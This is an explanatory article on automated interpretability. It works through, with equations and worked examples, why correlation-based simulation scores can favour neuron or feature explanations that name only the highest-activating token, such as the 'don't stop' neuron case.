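# Why correlation scores can reward neuron explanations that name only the highest-activating token

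## How a neuron explanation is written and scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe in plain words what the parts of another neural network respond to. Researchers most often try to describe neurons, which are units that output a number for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A description can be wrong, so it needs a score. One common way to score it is to have a language model predict the neuron's numbers from the description alone, then correlate the predictions with the real numbers.

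If a neuron fires on "stop" only when "don't" comes just before it, the explanation "the word *stop*" is wrong about most occurrences of the word, yet it can still score highly. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source AI tools, noted in its 2024 post *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* that the predicting model could mark "stop" in every context and the correlation would still be high. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, who invented the method, had already run into this problem. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) credits co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

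This neuron activates most strongly on "stop", its peak token. The explanation "the word *stop*" is token-only, meaning that it names the peak token but doesn't describe the surrounding words or the neuron's other activations. A score can mislead in two ways. It may be equal for "the word *stop*" and "the word *stop* after *don't*", so that nobody can use the scores to determine which explanation is right. Or it may be higher for "the word *stop*", so that anyone who selects explanations by score will choose the wrong one. Showing that a score fails to separate the two explanations is not enough to show that it ranks the worse one first, which requires separate evidence.

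### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each neuron computes one number per token, called its activation, and is said to fire when that number is well above zero. The layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the same neuron can have a high activation on "stop" in one sentence and zero in the next.

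OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, wrote in its 2023 summary of the project that researchers want to look inside models because outputs may not reveal whether a model relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. Until then, people had inspected neurons by hand, which does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. OpenAI proposed having GPT-4, its large language model at the time, inspect the neurons instead.

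Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on two or more unrelated things, and no short sentence fits such a neuron well. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for better units to explain. They started from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in the space of activations. To find these directions they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer. It takes the vector $\mathbf{x}$ of the language model's internal activations on a token and computes a list of coefficients

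$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i \mathbf{f}_i$. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1 .$$

The squared-error term keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original, and the penalty weighted by $\alpha$ pushes most coefficients to zero. Each direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a sparse-autoencoder feature, and its coefficient $c_i$ is the feature's activation on the token. A feature, like a neuron, has one activation per token, so researchers explain and score both in the same way.

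### Writing the explanation

Bills and colleagues explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 as both the explainer, which writes the explanation, and the simulator, which predicts activations from it.

To explain a neuron, OpenAI's team ran the model over 50,000 texts and drew the explainer's examples from the 20 with the highest activations, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of seminar notes on the method. The team had found that strongly activating examples led to better explanations than random ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the prompt contained five excerpts of 64 tokens each, with an activation beside every token. The raw activations are arbitrary decimals, so the team set negative values to zero, scaled the rest to a range from 0 to 10 and rounded them to whole numbers. If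 a neuron fired on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the team used a modified prompt that listed only the tokens with non-zero values, to avoid long runs of zeros.

For the neuron in the example, the explainer would receive five passages in which "stop" has a 9 or a 10 and nearly everything else has a 0, and would write a short phrase to account for the pattern. Both "the word *stop*" and "the word *stop* after *don't*" fit those five passages perfectly. Only a passage in which "stop" appears without activating the neuron could distinguish them, and a search for the highest activations does not target such passages.

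### Predicting the activations and correlating them

The simulator now receives the explanation and a text that the explainer has not seen, without the neuron's activations. For each token, it predicts the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10.

In practice, the simulator has to expose the probabilities behind its answers, which has limited the choice of models. Cunningham and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the explainer but switched to GPT-3.5 for the simulation because OpenAI's public interface did not return probabilities for GPT-4. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) reports the same obstacle and a similar substitution. The probabilities also allow predictions that are not whole numbers. For example, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, averages ten possible levels, weighting each by the probability the simulator gives it.

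The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two series. Write $a_i$ for the real activation on token $i$, $p_i$ for the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ for their averages. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}} .$$

A token adds to the numerator when its real and predicted values are both above or both below their averages, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values. A score of 0 means the two have no linear relation, which is what guessing gives on average, and a negative score means the predictions tend to be high where the real values are low. As Chen notes, OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all test texts into one series before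 correlating, rather than averaging a separate correlation for each text. The score therefore reflects differences between whole texts as well as differences between tokens within a text.

Suppose a neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. The predictions 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 score 1, as do 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 7, 2, 2, because multiplying every prediction by a positive constant or adding the same amount to each doesn't change $r$. This is convenient because the simulator has no access to the neuron's natural units, but it also means that the score depends only on the pattern of highs and lows. If the simulator wrongly predicts a high activation on the last token, giving 0, 0, 10, 0, 10, the score drops to about 0.61.

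Scores vary a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features from one of their autoencoders. Among these, the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the activations predicted from that last explanation had a slight negative correlation with the real ones.

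Correlation was in fact the cheaper stand-in for a more demanding test. Atkinson and Feucht describe ablation scoring, which Bills and colleagues treated as the better measure. It overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the network runs, and measures how far the network's output probabilities shift. It then compares that shift with the one that results from overwriting the neuron with its average value:

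$$1 - \frac{\text{average shift with simulated activations}}{\text{average shift with the mean activation}} .$$

In ablation scoring, a perfect simulation leaves the network's outputs unchanged and scores 1, and a simulation no better than a constant scores 0. This method requires extra runs of the network for every neuron. The team found that correlation tracked the ablation score reasonably well, and they mostly used correlation. They also checked that people tended to prefer higher-scoring explanations, partly to rule out explanations that predict well in a way no human could follow.

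### Which texts the score uses

The correlation depends on which texts are used, and the choice of texts is a compromise. A random sample would represent the neuron's ordinary use, but it would have to be very large to include strong activations, because most neurons rarely fire strongly. If a neuron fires strongly on one token in 100,000, a sample of 640 random tokens has well under a one per cent chance of containing a strong activation. Collecting five on average would take half a million tokens, or nearly 8,000 texts of 64 tokens, and the simulator would have to predict a value for each token. OpenAI had hundreds of thousands of neurons to score and described the procedure as compute-intensive even without such samples.

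Bills and colleagues reported two versions of the score. Random-only scoring uses five randomly drawn texts, while top-and-random scoring uses five of the neuron's highest-activating texts and five random ones. Cunningham and colleagues used top-and-random scoring. Their top texts were different from the five that the explainer saw, their random texts had to show some variation in activation, and the ten texts totaled 640 tokens. They say that random texts alone would be preferable with a large enough sample, but that a small random sample will contain strong activations only for the most common features.

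Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for the mixture. No simple explanation covers everything a polysemantic neuron does, so a low random-only score may be due more to the neuron than to the method. The highest activations are more likely to share a single meaning, so testing on them shows how well the method would do if researchers had solved polysemanticity.

Cunningham and colleagues, like Bills and colleagues before them, found significantly lower scores on random samples alone than on a mix of top-activating and random samples, partly because small random samples contain few strong activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* says that including top-activating samples reduces variance but introduces some bias toward high-activation patterns. This bias is directly relevant to explanations that name only the highest-activating token.

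### Results in 2023 and use since

OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of those neurons as "not very interesting". The vast majority scored poorly. Chen reports an average of 0.160 on a sample of 400 neurons from the release. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. More capable explainer models also scored higher, though GPT-4 still did worse than human writers. Scores fell as the network being explained grew. Searching for easily explained directions in activation space, instead of explaining single neurons, improved scores most. Atkinson and Feucht report that this search reached an average of 0.718 in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for the neurons themselves.

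OpenAI explained its threshold score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. That claim is narrower than it may sound, since "the word *stop*" accounts for the top-activating behaviour of a "don't stop" neuron.

Researchers still use the simulation score, though the models of 2023 are long out of date. Cunningham and colleagues soon applied it to sparse autoencoders, using it to argue that their features were easier to interpret than the directions found by older methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests it as one of four measures on autoencoder features. For features from Pythia-160M, a small open model, the paper reports mean simulation scores between 0.567 and 0.705, depending on the collection of texts. These scores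 are hard to compare with OpenAI's, which are much lower, because the paper describes a prediction for every token but the prompt it prints calls for one number per text, which is an easier task.

Chen's rescoring of the 2023 data allows a cleaner comparison because it changes only the simulator, keeping GPT-4's explanations and OpenAI's test texts. Across the 400 neurons, the average score was 0.197 with Jev, a commercial decision model, as the simulator, 0.160 with GPT-4, and 0.125 with an open model with 8 billion parameters. Chen did not test any current closed language model as a simulator, so it is unclear how much a stronger one would raise the low average.

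### Recall and precision

Recall and precision, two older measures, help describe what is wrong with the explanation "the word *stop*". Recall is the share of the neuron's real activations that the explanation covers. Precision is the share of cases matching the explanation in which the neuron fires.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary neuron in an image model. It sees six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the three pets and on nothing else. Here is how four explanations do:

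| Explanation | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

"Dog" matches only two of the three pictures on which the neuron fires, but it has perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog. "Animal" has perfect recall because it matches all three, but it also matches the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, on which the neuron does not fire. Scoring by precision alone would therefore rate "dog" as highly as the correct explanation, and scoring by recall alone would do the same for "animal".

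Both kinds of error lower the Pearson correlation, at least on a balanced set of pictures. If we add six pictures without animals and code every firing and every match as 1 and the rest as 0, "pet" scores 1, "dog" about 0.77 and "animal" about 0.58.

A token-only explanation is too narrow if the neuron also fires on something unrelated to its peak token, which lowers the explanation's recall. It is too broad if the neuron fires on that token only in certain contexts, which lowers its precision. The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad for the "stop" neuron, which fires only when "stop" follows "don't". Suppose a collection of texts contains "stop" 1,000 times, 30 of them after "don't". The explanation covers all 30 firings, so its recall is 1, but the neuron fires on only 30 of the 1,000 matches, so its precision is 0.03. This is the kind of error EleutherAI means when it calls the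 simulation score biased toward recall. Five of the ten test texts come from among the 30 firings, and the other five may well not contain "stop" at all, so the score may not reflect the low precision.

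## Why the strongest activations dominate a correlation

Many neurons fire strongly on one token and more weakly on several others. Leaving out the weaker tokens may hardly lower an explanation's simulation score, because the correlation gives large activations far more weight than small ones.

### What each token adds to the score

In the numerator of the correlation, each token contributes the product of two deviations from the average, one for its real activation and one for its predicted activation. When the predictions are exactly right, the two deviations are equal, so their product is a square. A correctly predicted token whose activation is ten units above the average therefore contributes 100 times as much as one that is one unit above it. Most neurons are inactive on most tokens, so the average is close to zero and a correctly predicted token contributes close to the square of its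 activation.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used this unevenness to reduce the number of labels they needed. They paid people to mark which images contained the concept named in an explanation of a vision neuron. Labelling the whole image set for a single explanation would have cost about $600, so they sampled images. They drew images more often when a cheap model's guess implied a large product, then corrected the average for the uneven sampling. This took about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for similar accuracy. Sampling by the squared activation alone also did much better than uniform sampling. Both methods help because some images contribute much more to the correlation than others.

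### An example with twenty tokens

In a hypothetical example, a text has 20 tokens. A neuron's activation is 10 on one token, 2 on each of four others and 0 on the remaining fifteen, so its average activation is 0.9.

Given a token-only explanation, the simulator predicts 10 on the peak token and 0 everywhere else, with an average of 0.5. The tokens then contribute as follows:

| Tokens | Real activation | Predicted | Product of deviations, each | Total |
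|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 peak token | 10 | 10 | 9.1 × 9.5 = 86.45 | 86.45 |
| 4 weaker tokens | 2 | 0 | 1.1 × (−0.5) = −0.55 | −2.20 |
| 15 silent tokens | 0 | 0 | (−0.9) × (−0.5) = 0.45 | 6.75 |

The products add up to 91. Dividing by $\sqrt{99.8}\times\sqrt{95} \approx 97.4$ gives a score of 0.93. The explanation misses four of the five active tokens, so its recall is only 0.2, but those four misses subtract just 2.2 from the total.

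Another explanation might cover all five active tokens without identifying the strongest. The simulator then predicts 5 on each of them and 0 elsewhere. The products add up to 67.5, the denominator is about 96.7, and the score is 0.70. Any other positive number, used on all five tokens, would give the same score. This explanation has perfect recall and precision, but it scores well below the one that misses most of the active tokens.

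The squares account for the gap. The peak contributes 100 to the sum of squared activations and the four weaker tokens contribute 16 between them, so the peak holds 86% of the total. (Subtracting the average first brings its share down to 83%.)

Both faults of the score appear here. The token-only explanation loses only 0.07 for leaving out four active tokens, which is a failure to penalise it. It also beats an explanation that identifies every active token, which is a wrong ranking. The wrong ranking needs a tall peak. Suppose a long and mostly silent text has $m$ weaker tokens for every peak, and the peak is $k$ times as high as the weaker activations. With averages close to zero, the token-only explanation scores

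$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2+m}}, \qquad\text{and the flat one scores}\qquad \frac{k+m}{\sqrt{m+1}\,\sqrt{k^2+m}}.$$

The token-only score is higher when $k > 1 + \sqrt{m+1}$, where $k$ is the ratio of the peak activation to the weaker ones and $m$ is the number of weaker tokens per peak. The peak must be more than about 3.2 times as high as the weaker activations when there are four weaker tokens per peak, and more than 11 times as high when there are 99. Weak activations can therefore outweigh a peak if there are enough of them.

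This may be why some neuroscientists have the opposite complaint. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024) compares models that predict the recorded responses of biological neurons. Pearson correlation was a good measure of how well a model fit a neuron's overall pattern of responses, but it often failed to reflect how well the model predicted the peak. In one comparison, the model with the higher correlation predicted the peak less well. A neuron that responds moderately to many stimuli would produce this result, because those responses together carry more weight in the correlation than the few strongest.

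### What the explanation and the simulator can convey

The flat explanation in the example scores lower because it omits how strongly the neuron fires on each word. If it described the neuron as firing strongly on one word and weakly on four others, the simulator could predict 10 for the first and 2 for each of the rest, which would score 1. The predictions wouldn't have to be that accurate. With 10 on the peak, any prediction between 0 and about 4.4 on the weaker tokens scores higher than the token-only explanation. Predicting 3 scores 0.99, while predicting 5 scores 0.91, just below the token-only explanation.

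The correlation ranks a complete description first, provided that the description states the relative strengths and the simulator turns them into roughly the right numbers. Explanations are usually short phrases, which can easily leave out the strengths. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post that applies the method to sparse autoencoders, says that an explanation should convey how strongly a feature will fire. Its example, "the feature activates on legal terminology", gives no strengths, yet in the post's illustration the simulator predicts 10 for "lawyer" and 8 for "court". The difference can only come from the simulator's estimate of which word is more typical of legal language, which may not match how strongly the feature fires on each word.

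The simulator's instructions may not help much. The prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print is for predicting how strongly a feature would activate, but it defines only the ends of the scale, with 0 for no activation and 10 for a very strong one. Given the explanation "legal terminology", a simulator could reasonably put 10 on every legal term. That flat prediction would score lower than a token-only explanation whenever one term's activation is much higher than the rest. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) avoid the problem by writing explanations as weighted sums of concepts, which give the strengths as numbers.

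### Whether strong activations deserve the weight

One might defend the correlation by arguing that strong activations matter most to the network, so an explanation that gets them right captures most of what the neuron does. Some mathematics supports this. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) considers the effect of removing a feature from a model as it processes a text. If the feature's direction has length 1, the squared size of the resulting change to the model's internal vectors equals the sum of the feature's squared activations. If the neuron in the twenty-token example were such a feature, removing it would make a change of squared size 116, with 100 of that at the peak. By this measure, 86% is the right weight for the peak.

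But the squared size of a change inside the network doesn't measure its effect on the output. In the weighted sum that a sparse autoencoder computes, a feature's direct contribution grows in proportion to its activation, not to the square. In the example, the peak therefore supplies 10 of the 18 units of activation, or 56%, and the four weaker tokens supply the other 44%. Later layers may amplify or dampen either contribution. The simulation score can't show how much each one affects the output because, as Bills and colleagues acknowledged, their method describes a neuron's response to text but not its downstream effects. A neuron that fires on full stops, for instance, might help the model predict a capital letter or keep count of sentences.

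Settling it requires an intervention. Oikarinen and Weng carried one out on ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. They set each neuron to 0, one at a time, and ran the network on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For every image they measured the change in the network's accuracy and in its loss, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. They expressed each change as a fraction of the network's total and averaged the two to get the neuron's influence on that image. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and worked out how much of its total influence came from the top of the ranking:

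| Images with the highest activations | Share of influence, first layer | Share of influence, last block of layers | Share of influence, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The top 2% of images account for about 10% of the influence, about five times what they would if every image mattered equally. The top 15 images each have between eight and nine times the average influence. The defence is right to that extent, but together those 15 images account for only about a quarter of one per cent of what the neuron does. MILAN, a system that explains vision neurons, uses only those 15 images. Another system, CLIP-Dissect, uses the top 100, which account for about 1.5%.

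The table also allows a rough check of whether influence grows with the square of the activation. In the last block, each image in the top 0.03% has about 10.6 times the average influence. Images between the top 2% and the top 10% each have about 3.2 times the average, and those between the top 10% and the top half about 1.1 times. Influence per image therefore falls by a factor of between 3 and 10 from the top of the ranking to the edge of the top tenth. One neuron that Oikarinen and Weng display from this block has activations of at least 6.37 on its top 0.01% of images and 1.13 at the edge of the top tenth, so the squares differ by a factor of about 32. This compares a single neuron with an average over the whole block, so it only suggests that influence grows more slowly than the square of the activation.

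Two choices in the experiment probably make influence look more evenly spread than it is. Oikarinen and Weng added up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so small, haphazard changes on thousands of images can add up to a large share. They also replaced each activation with 0 instead of the neuron's average, so an image counts as influenced even when the neuron is at its usual level, whereas a constant level has no effect on a correlation.

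Their other results are more favorable to the correlation. They also scored the explanations with a version of OpenAI's ablation score, which rose roughly with the square of the correlation. For neurons in the last block, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.19 on correlation and 0.02 on ablation, while the best of the weighted sums averaged 0.38 and 0.07. Explanations with higher correlations therefore tended to be better stand-ins for the neuron. But this is a pattern across many neurons and several explanation methods, on test images not selected for high activations. It doesn't show that the correlation would be higher for the better of two explanations of the same neuron, one naming only the token and the other fuller.

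### How far the vision results carry over to language models

The percentages do not carry over to sparse-autoencoder features. In ResNet-50, the lower half of the ranking still accounts for more than a fifth of the influence, so the neurons must be active on many of those images, because setting a silent neuron to 0 changes nothing. Features are much sparser, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most are active on less than 0.1% of the data. For such a feature, the top 0.2% of tokens would include every activation and therefore all of the influence. The useful comparison would be among the active tokens alone, and the vision experiment doesn't make it.

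Researchers also disagree about how much a feature's weaker activations add. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that features are more likely than neurons to have a single meaning, so the highest activations alone may describe a feature better than they describe a neuron. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts the AI company's evidence that one feature of its Claude model corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge at very high activation levels, but argues that a feature is not the same thing as its highest-activating examples. If the weaker activations have the same meaning as the strong ones, an explanation loses little by ignoring them, provided it names that meaning and not just the highest-activating token.

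### Whether a feature fires, or how strongly

In the view of Paulo and colleagues, an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier that separates the texts on which a feature fires from those on which it doesn't, without emphasizing how strongly it fires. They argue that features are so sparse that a predictor could capture most of the variance by predicting the feature's average non-zero activation wherever it expected the feature to fire, and 0 everywhere else. Statisticians often treat data with many zeros in a similar way, using one component for the zeros and another for the remaining values. Judged as classifiers, the flat explanation in the twenty-token example is good and the token-only explanation is poor, which reverses the order of their simulation scores.

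Sparsity alone isn't enough to make the argument work. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $\pi$ of tokens, and its activations on those tokens have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A perfect two-output predictor captures this share of the variance:

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\mu^2}{(1-\pi)\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

As firing becomes rarer, the share approaches $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, which depends only on how much the non-zero activations vary relative to their mean. If they are all equal, the predictor captures 100%. If they are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, it captures 75%, which gives a simulation score of 0.87. In the twenty-token example, where $\mu$ is 3.6 and $\sigma$ is 3.2, it captures 49%, and the square root of this is the flat explanation's score of 0.70. Paulo and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for features whose activations are fairly even, but wrong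 for features with one activation far larger than the rest.

Paulo and colleagues have some evidence that real features are closer to the even kind. They scored 800 explanations of features from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using both simulation and fuzzing, a yes-or-no test in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. They interpret this to mean that, with activations this sparse, simulation is mostly a matter of identifying which tokens have non-zero activations. However, their activating texts came in equal numbers from ten levels of activation strength, so the strongest made up a smaller share of the test than in top-and-random scoring, where they make up half.

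A yes-or-no test also discards information that the correlation keeps. In the twenty-token example, it would penalise the token-only explanation for missing four tokens, but it would give the same score to the flat explanation and to one that correctly identifies the strongest token.

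## Neurons that respond to a word only in certain contexts

In the twenty-token example, the token-only explanation left out tokens on which the neuron fires. For a context-dependent neuron, which fires on a word only when certain other words surround it, a token-only explanation is too broad and predicts many firings that don't happen. Those false predictions lower the simulation score only if the test texts contain the word in its other contexts, which they probably don't if the word is uncommon.

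### The "don't stop" neuron

Leo Gao found this neuron during the 2023 OpenAI project. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe it as firing at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and report that an explanation covering every "stop" still gets a high score. They don't give that score or the score of a fuller explanation. The case therefore shows that the scoring failed to penalise the token-only explanation, but not that it ranked that explanation above a fuller one.

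Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 16 million features, the largest on GPT-4's activations, and wanted to know whether the features had simple explanations. Many seemed to, because people who looked at random activating texts quickly recognised a pattern. Gao and colleagues warned that this impression could be an illusion, since the explanation that comes to mind may be too broad, with good recall but poor precision. They thought the simulation score would not reliably catch this error because it "disproportionately depends on recall". They added that the problem becomes more severe as autoencoders grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

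EleutherAI restated the case with "won't" in place of "can't" and also described the opposite mistake. The explanation "the word *stop* after *don't*" is right whenever it predicts that the neuron will fire, but it misses the times the neuron fires after "won't", so it has high precision and low recall.

### The score over all text

Suppose the neuron is all-or-nothing, meaning it has the same activation every time it fires and 0 otherwise. Let $w$ be the share of all tokens that are the word "stop", and let $P$ be the share of those on which the neuron fires, which is the precision of the explanation "the word *stop*". The neuron then fires on a share $Pw$ of all tokens. Given this explanation, the simulator predicts that the neuron fires on every "stop" and nowhere else.

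Code a firing as 1 and silence as 0, in both series. Every real firing is also a predicted one, so the covariance is $Pw - Pw\cdot w = Pw(1-w)$. The variances are $Pw(1-Pw)$ for the real series and $w(1-w)$ for the predicted one. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{Pw(1-w)}{\sqrt{Pw(1-Pw)}\,\sqrt{w(1-w)}} = \sqrt{P}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{1-Pw}} .$$

For any uncommon word the second root is very close to 1, so the score is about the square root of the precision.

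Suppose "stop" occurs 100 times in a million tokens and the neuron fires on 10 of those occurrences. The token-only explanation has a precision of 0.1 and scores about 0.32, while the correct explanation scores 1. Correlation over all text therefore separates the two explanations clearly. The score is still lenient, because it is roughly the square root of the precision. An explanation that is wrong on half of the word's occurrences scores 0.71.

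The same calculation works for an explanation that misses firings. If it covers a share $R$ of them and predicts no false ones, it scores about $\sqrt{R}$, and an explanation with both kinds of error scores about $\sqrt{PR}$. Precision and recall count equally in that formula, so any bias toward recall has to come from the texts that testers choose. (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng check how scores respond to overly broad explanations with what they call the Extra Labels Test.)

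Real neurons may not be all-or-nothing, which changes the result. Suppose the neuron's activation is 10 on the ten occurrences after "don't" or "can't" and 3 on the other ninety. Over all text, "the word *stop*" scores 0.87, while an explanation that predicts activation only after "don't" or "can't" scores 0.74. That order is reasonable because the neuron fires on every "stop". A better description would be that it fires on the word, most strongly after a negation. The complaint applies to neurons that are silent, or nearly so, without that context.

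### What ten short texts contain

Testers rarely score an explanation over all text. Top-and-random scoring uses five top-activating texts and five random ones. At 64 tokens each, the random texts total 320 tokens. With "stop" occurring 90 times per million tokens without activating the neuron, the random texts should contain 0.03 such occurrences on average, so the chance that they contain none is about 97%.

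Each of the five top texts contains a "stop" on which the neuron fires. If the neuron also fires on every other "stop" in those texts, the simulator's predictions match the real activations exactly, and the token-only explanation scores 1, as does the correct one. The token-only explanation gets this score even though it is wrong about nine of every ten occurrences of the word.

A hard negative is a text that resembles the activating ones but doesn't activate the neuron, which here means a text with an ordinary "stop" in it. One such "stop" among the 640 tokens lowers the token-only score only to 0.91, and two lower it to 0.84. The ten texts would have to contain about 42 of them to lower the score to 0.32, its value over all text.

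How often the word occurs makes a great difference. For an all-or-nothing neuron that fires on a tenth of a word's occurrences, the random half looks like this:

| Frequency of the word | Silent occurrences expected in 320 random tokens | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tokens | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 tokens | 0.29 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 tokens | 2.9 | 6% |

This problem therefore mostly affects neurons that respond to content words and rarer tokens. If a neuron fires on "the" or "of" only in certain contexts, the random texts will almost always include occurrences of the word where the neuron doesn't fire.

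These percentages treat each occurrence as independent, which isn't quite right because words cluster. A page about quitting smoking may say "stop" five times, while most other pages never do. Clustering makes it even less likely that five random texts contain the word, but the top texts already contain "stop" once, so they are more likely than most to contain it again. An ordinary "stop" would hurt the token-only explanation. Another "don't stop", as in a song chorus, would only add a firing. Because of clustering, any penalty is more likely to come from the top texts.

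### The cost of finding silent occurrences

A tester could use more random texts. "Stop" occurs without activating the feature 90 times per million tokens, so the tester would need about 11,000 tokens, or 174 texts of 64 tokens, to expect one such occurrence. EleutherAI measured that simulation uses roughly 24,000 prompt tokens for every five examples. If those examples were about as long as the texts here, simulating all 174 texts would take some 840,000 prompt tokens for a single feature.

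Gao and colleagues called precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used a method that needs much less compute. It was an improved version of N2G, from *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which writes explanations as short patterns of tokens instead of English sentences. N2G starts from a text on which the feature fires and looks for the shortest ending that keeps at least half of the original activation. For the "don't stop" neuron, this might be "don't stop". It then replaces each remaining token in turn with a padding token, and puts a wildcard wherever the feature still fires. Because the result is a pattern, a computer can check it against a large amount of text without running a language model as the simulator.

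Gao and colleagues built each explanation from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and measured recall on another 16. One feature's explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it almost never predicted a firing that didn't happen, but it missed nearly half of the real ones. Another feature's explanation had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. They acknowledged that the method can capture only very simple patterns, which makes it a poor substitute for checking an English explanation.

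An earlier version of the method provides some evidence that top texts contain false firings. *N2G* (2023) took the 20 highest-activating texts for each neuron, built patterns from half of them and tested the patterns on the other half. Precision dropped even on these texts, and *N2G* suggests that the patterns over-generalise and miss the context that made a neuron fire. This doesn't show how many of the false firings fell on a neuron's peak token.

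### How the token-only explanation can come out ahead

If the neuron fires on every "stop" in the test texts, the token-only explanation already gets the highest possible score. The correct, longer explanation can at best tie with it, and will score lower if anything goes wrong with the added detail.

One thing that can go wrong is the mistake EleutherAI described, an explanation that gives some of the right context but not all of it. Suppose that six of the neuron's ten firings per million tokens follow "don't" and four follow "can't", and that the five top texts split three to two. The scores are then:

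| Explanation | All text | Test texts with no silent "stop" | Test texts with one silent "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.32 | 1 | 0.91 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over all text, the explanation that mentions only "don't" is far better than "the word *stop*", which mentions no context. The test texts reverse this ranking. The "don't" explanation scores clearly worse on them, and it stays worse until they contain at least four occurrences of *stop* on which the neuron is silent. Missing two firings lowers its score, while predicting ninety false firings per million tokens hardly lowers the score of "the word *stop*".

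The simulator can also make mistakes. It can easily mark every "stop", but to apply an explanation with a condition, it has to check the preceding words. If it misses one of the five firings when given the correct explanation, that explanation scores 0.89, below the token-only one. This should happen less often with stronger models, but the first problem would remain even with a perfect simulator.

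### Why sparser features make it worse

Gao and colleagues state their expectation about sparser features without a derivation, but the arithmetic supports it. A larger autoencoder has room for narrower features, which fire on a smaller share of a word's occurrences. If a feature fires on one "stop" in 100 instead of one in ten, the token-only explanation's score over all text falls from 0.32 to 0.10. Its score on the test texts stays near 1, because a large enough collection still supplies five top texts in which the feature fires, and the chance that the random texts contain no "stop" on which the feature doesn't fire is still about 97%.

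Narrow features aren't hard to describe. Gao and colleagues found that N2G generally did best on autoencoders with more features in total and fewer active at once. Unlike an explanation that gives only the token, an N2G pattern can include the preceding tokens, so it can specify the narrow context in which a feature activates.

There is at least a general complaint that explainers leave the context out in practice. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) still describe feature explanations as tending to be overly broad, and they search for close negative sentences to expose the error.

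### When the token is the right explanation

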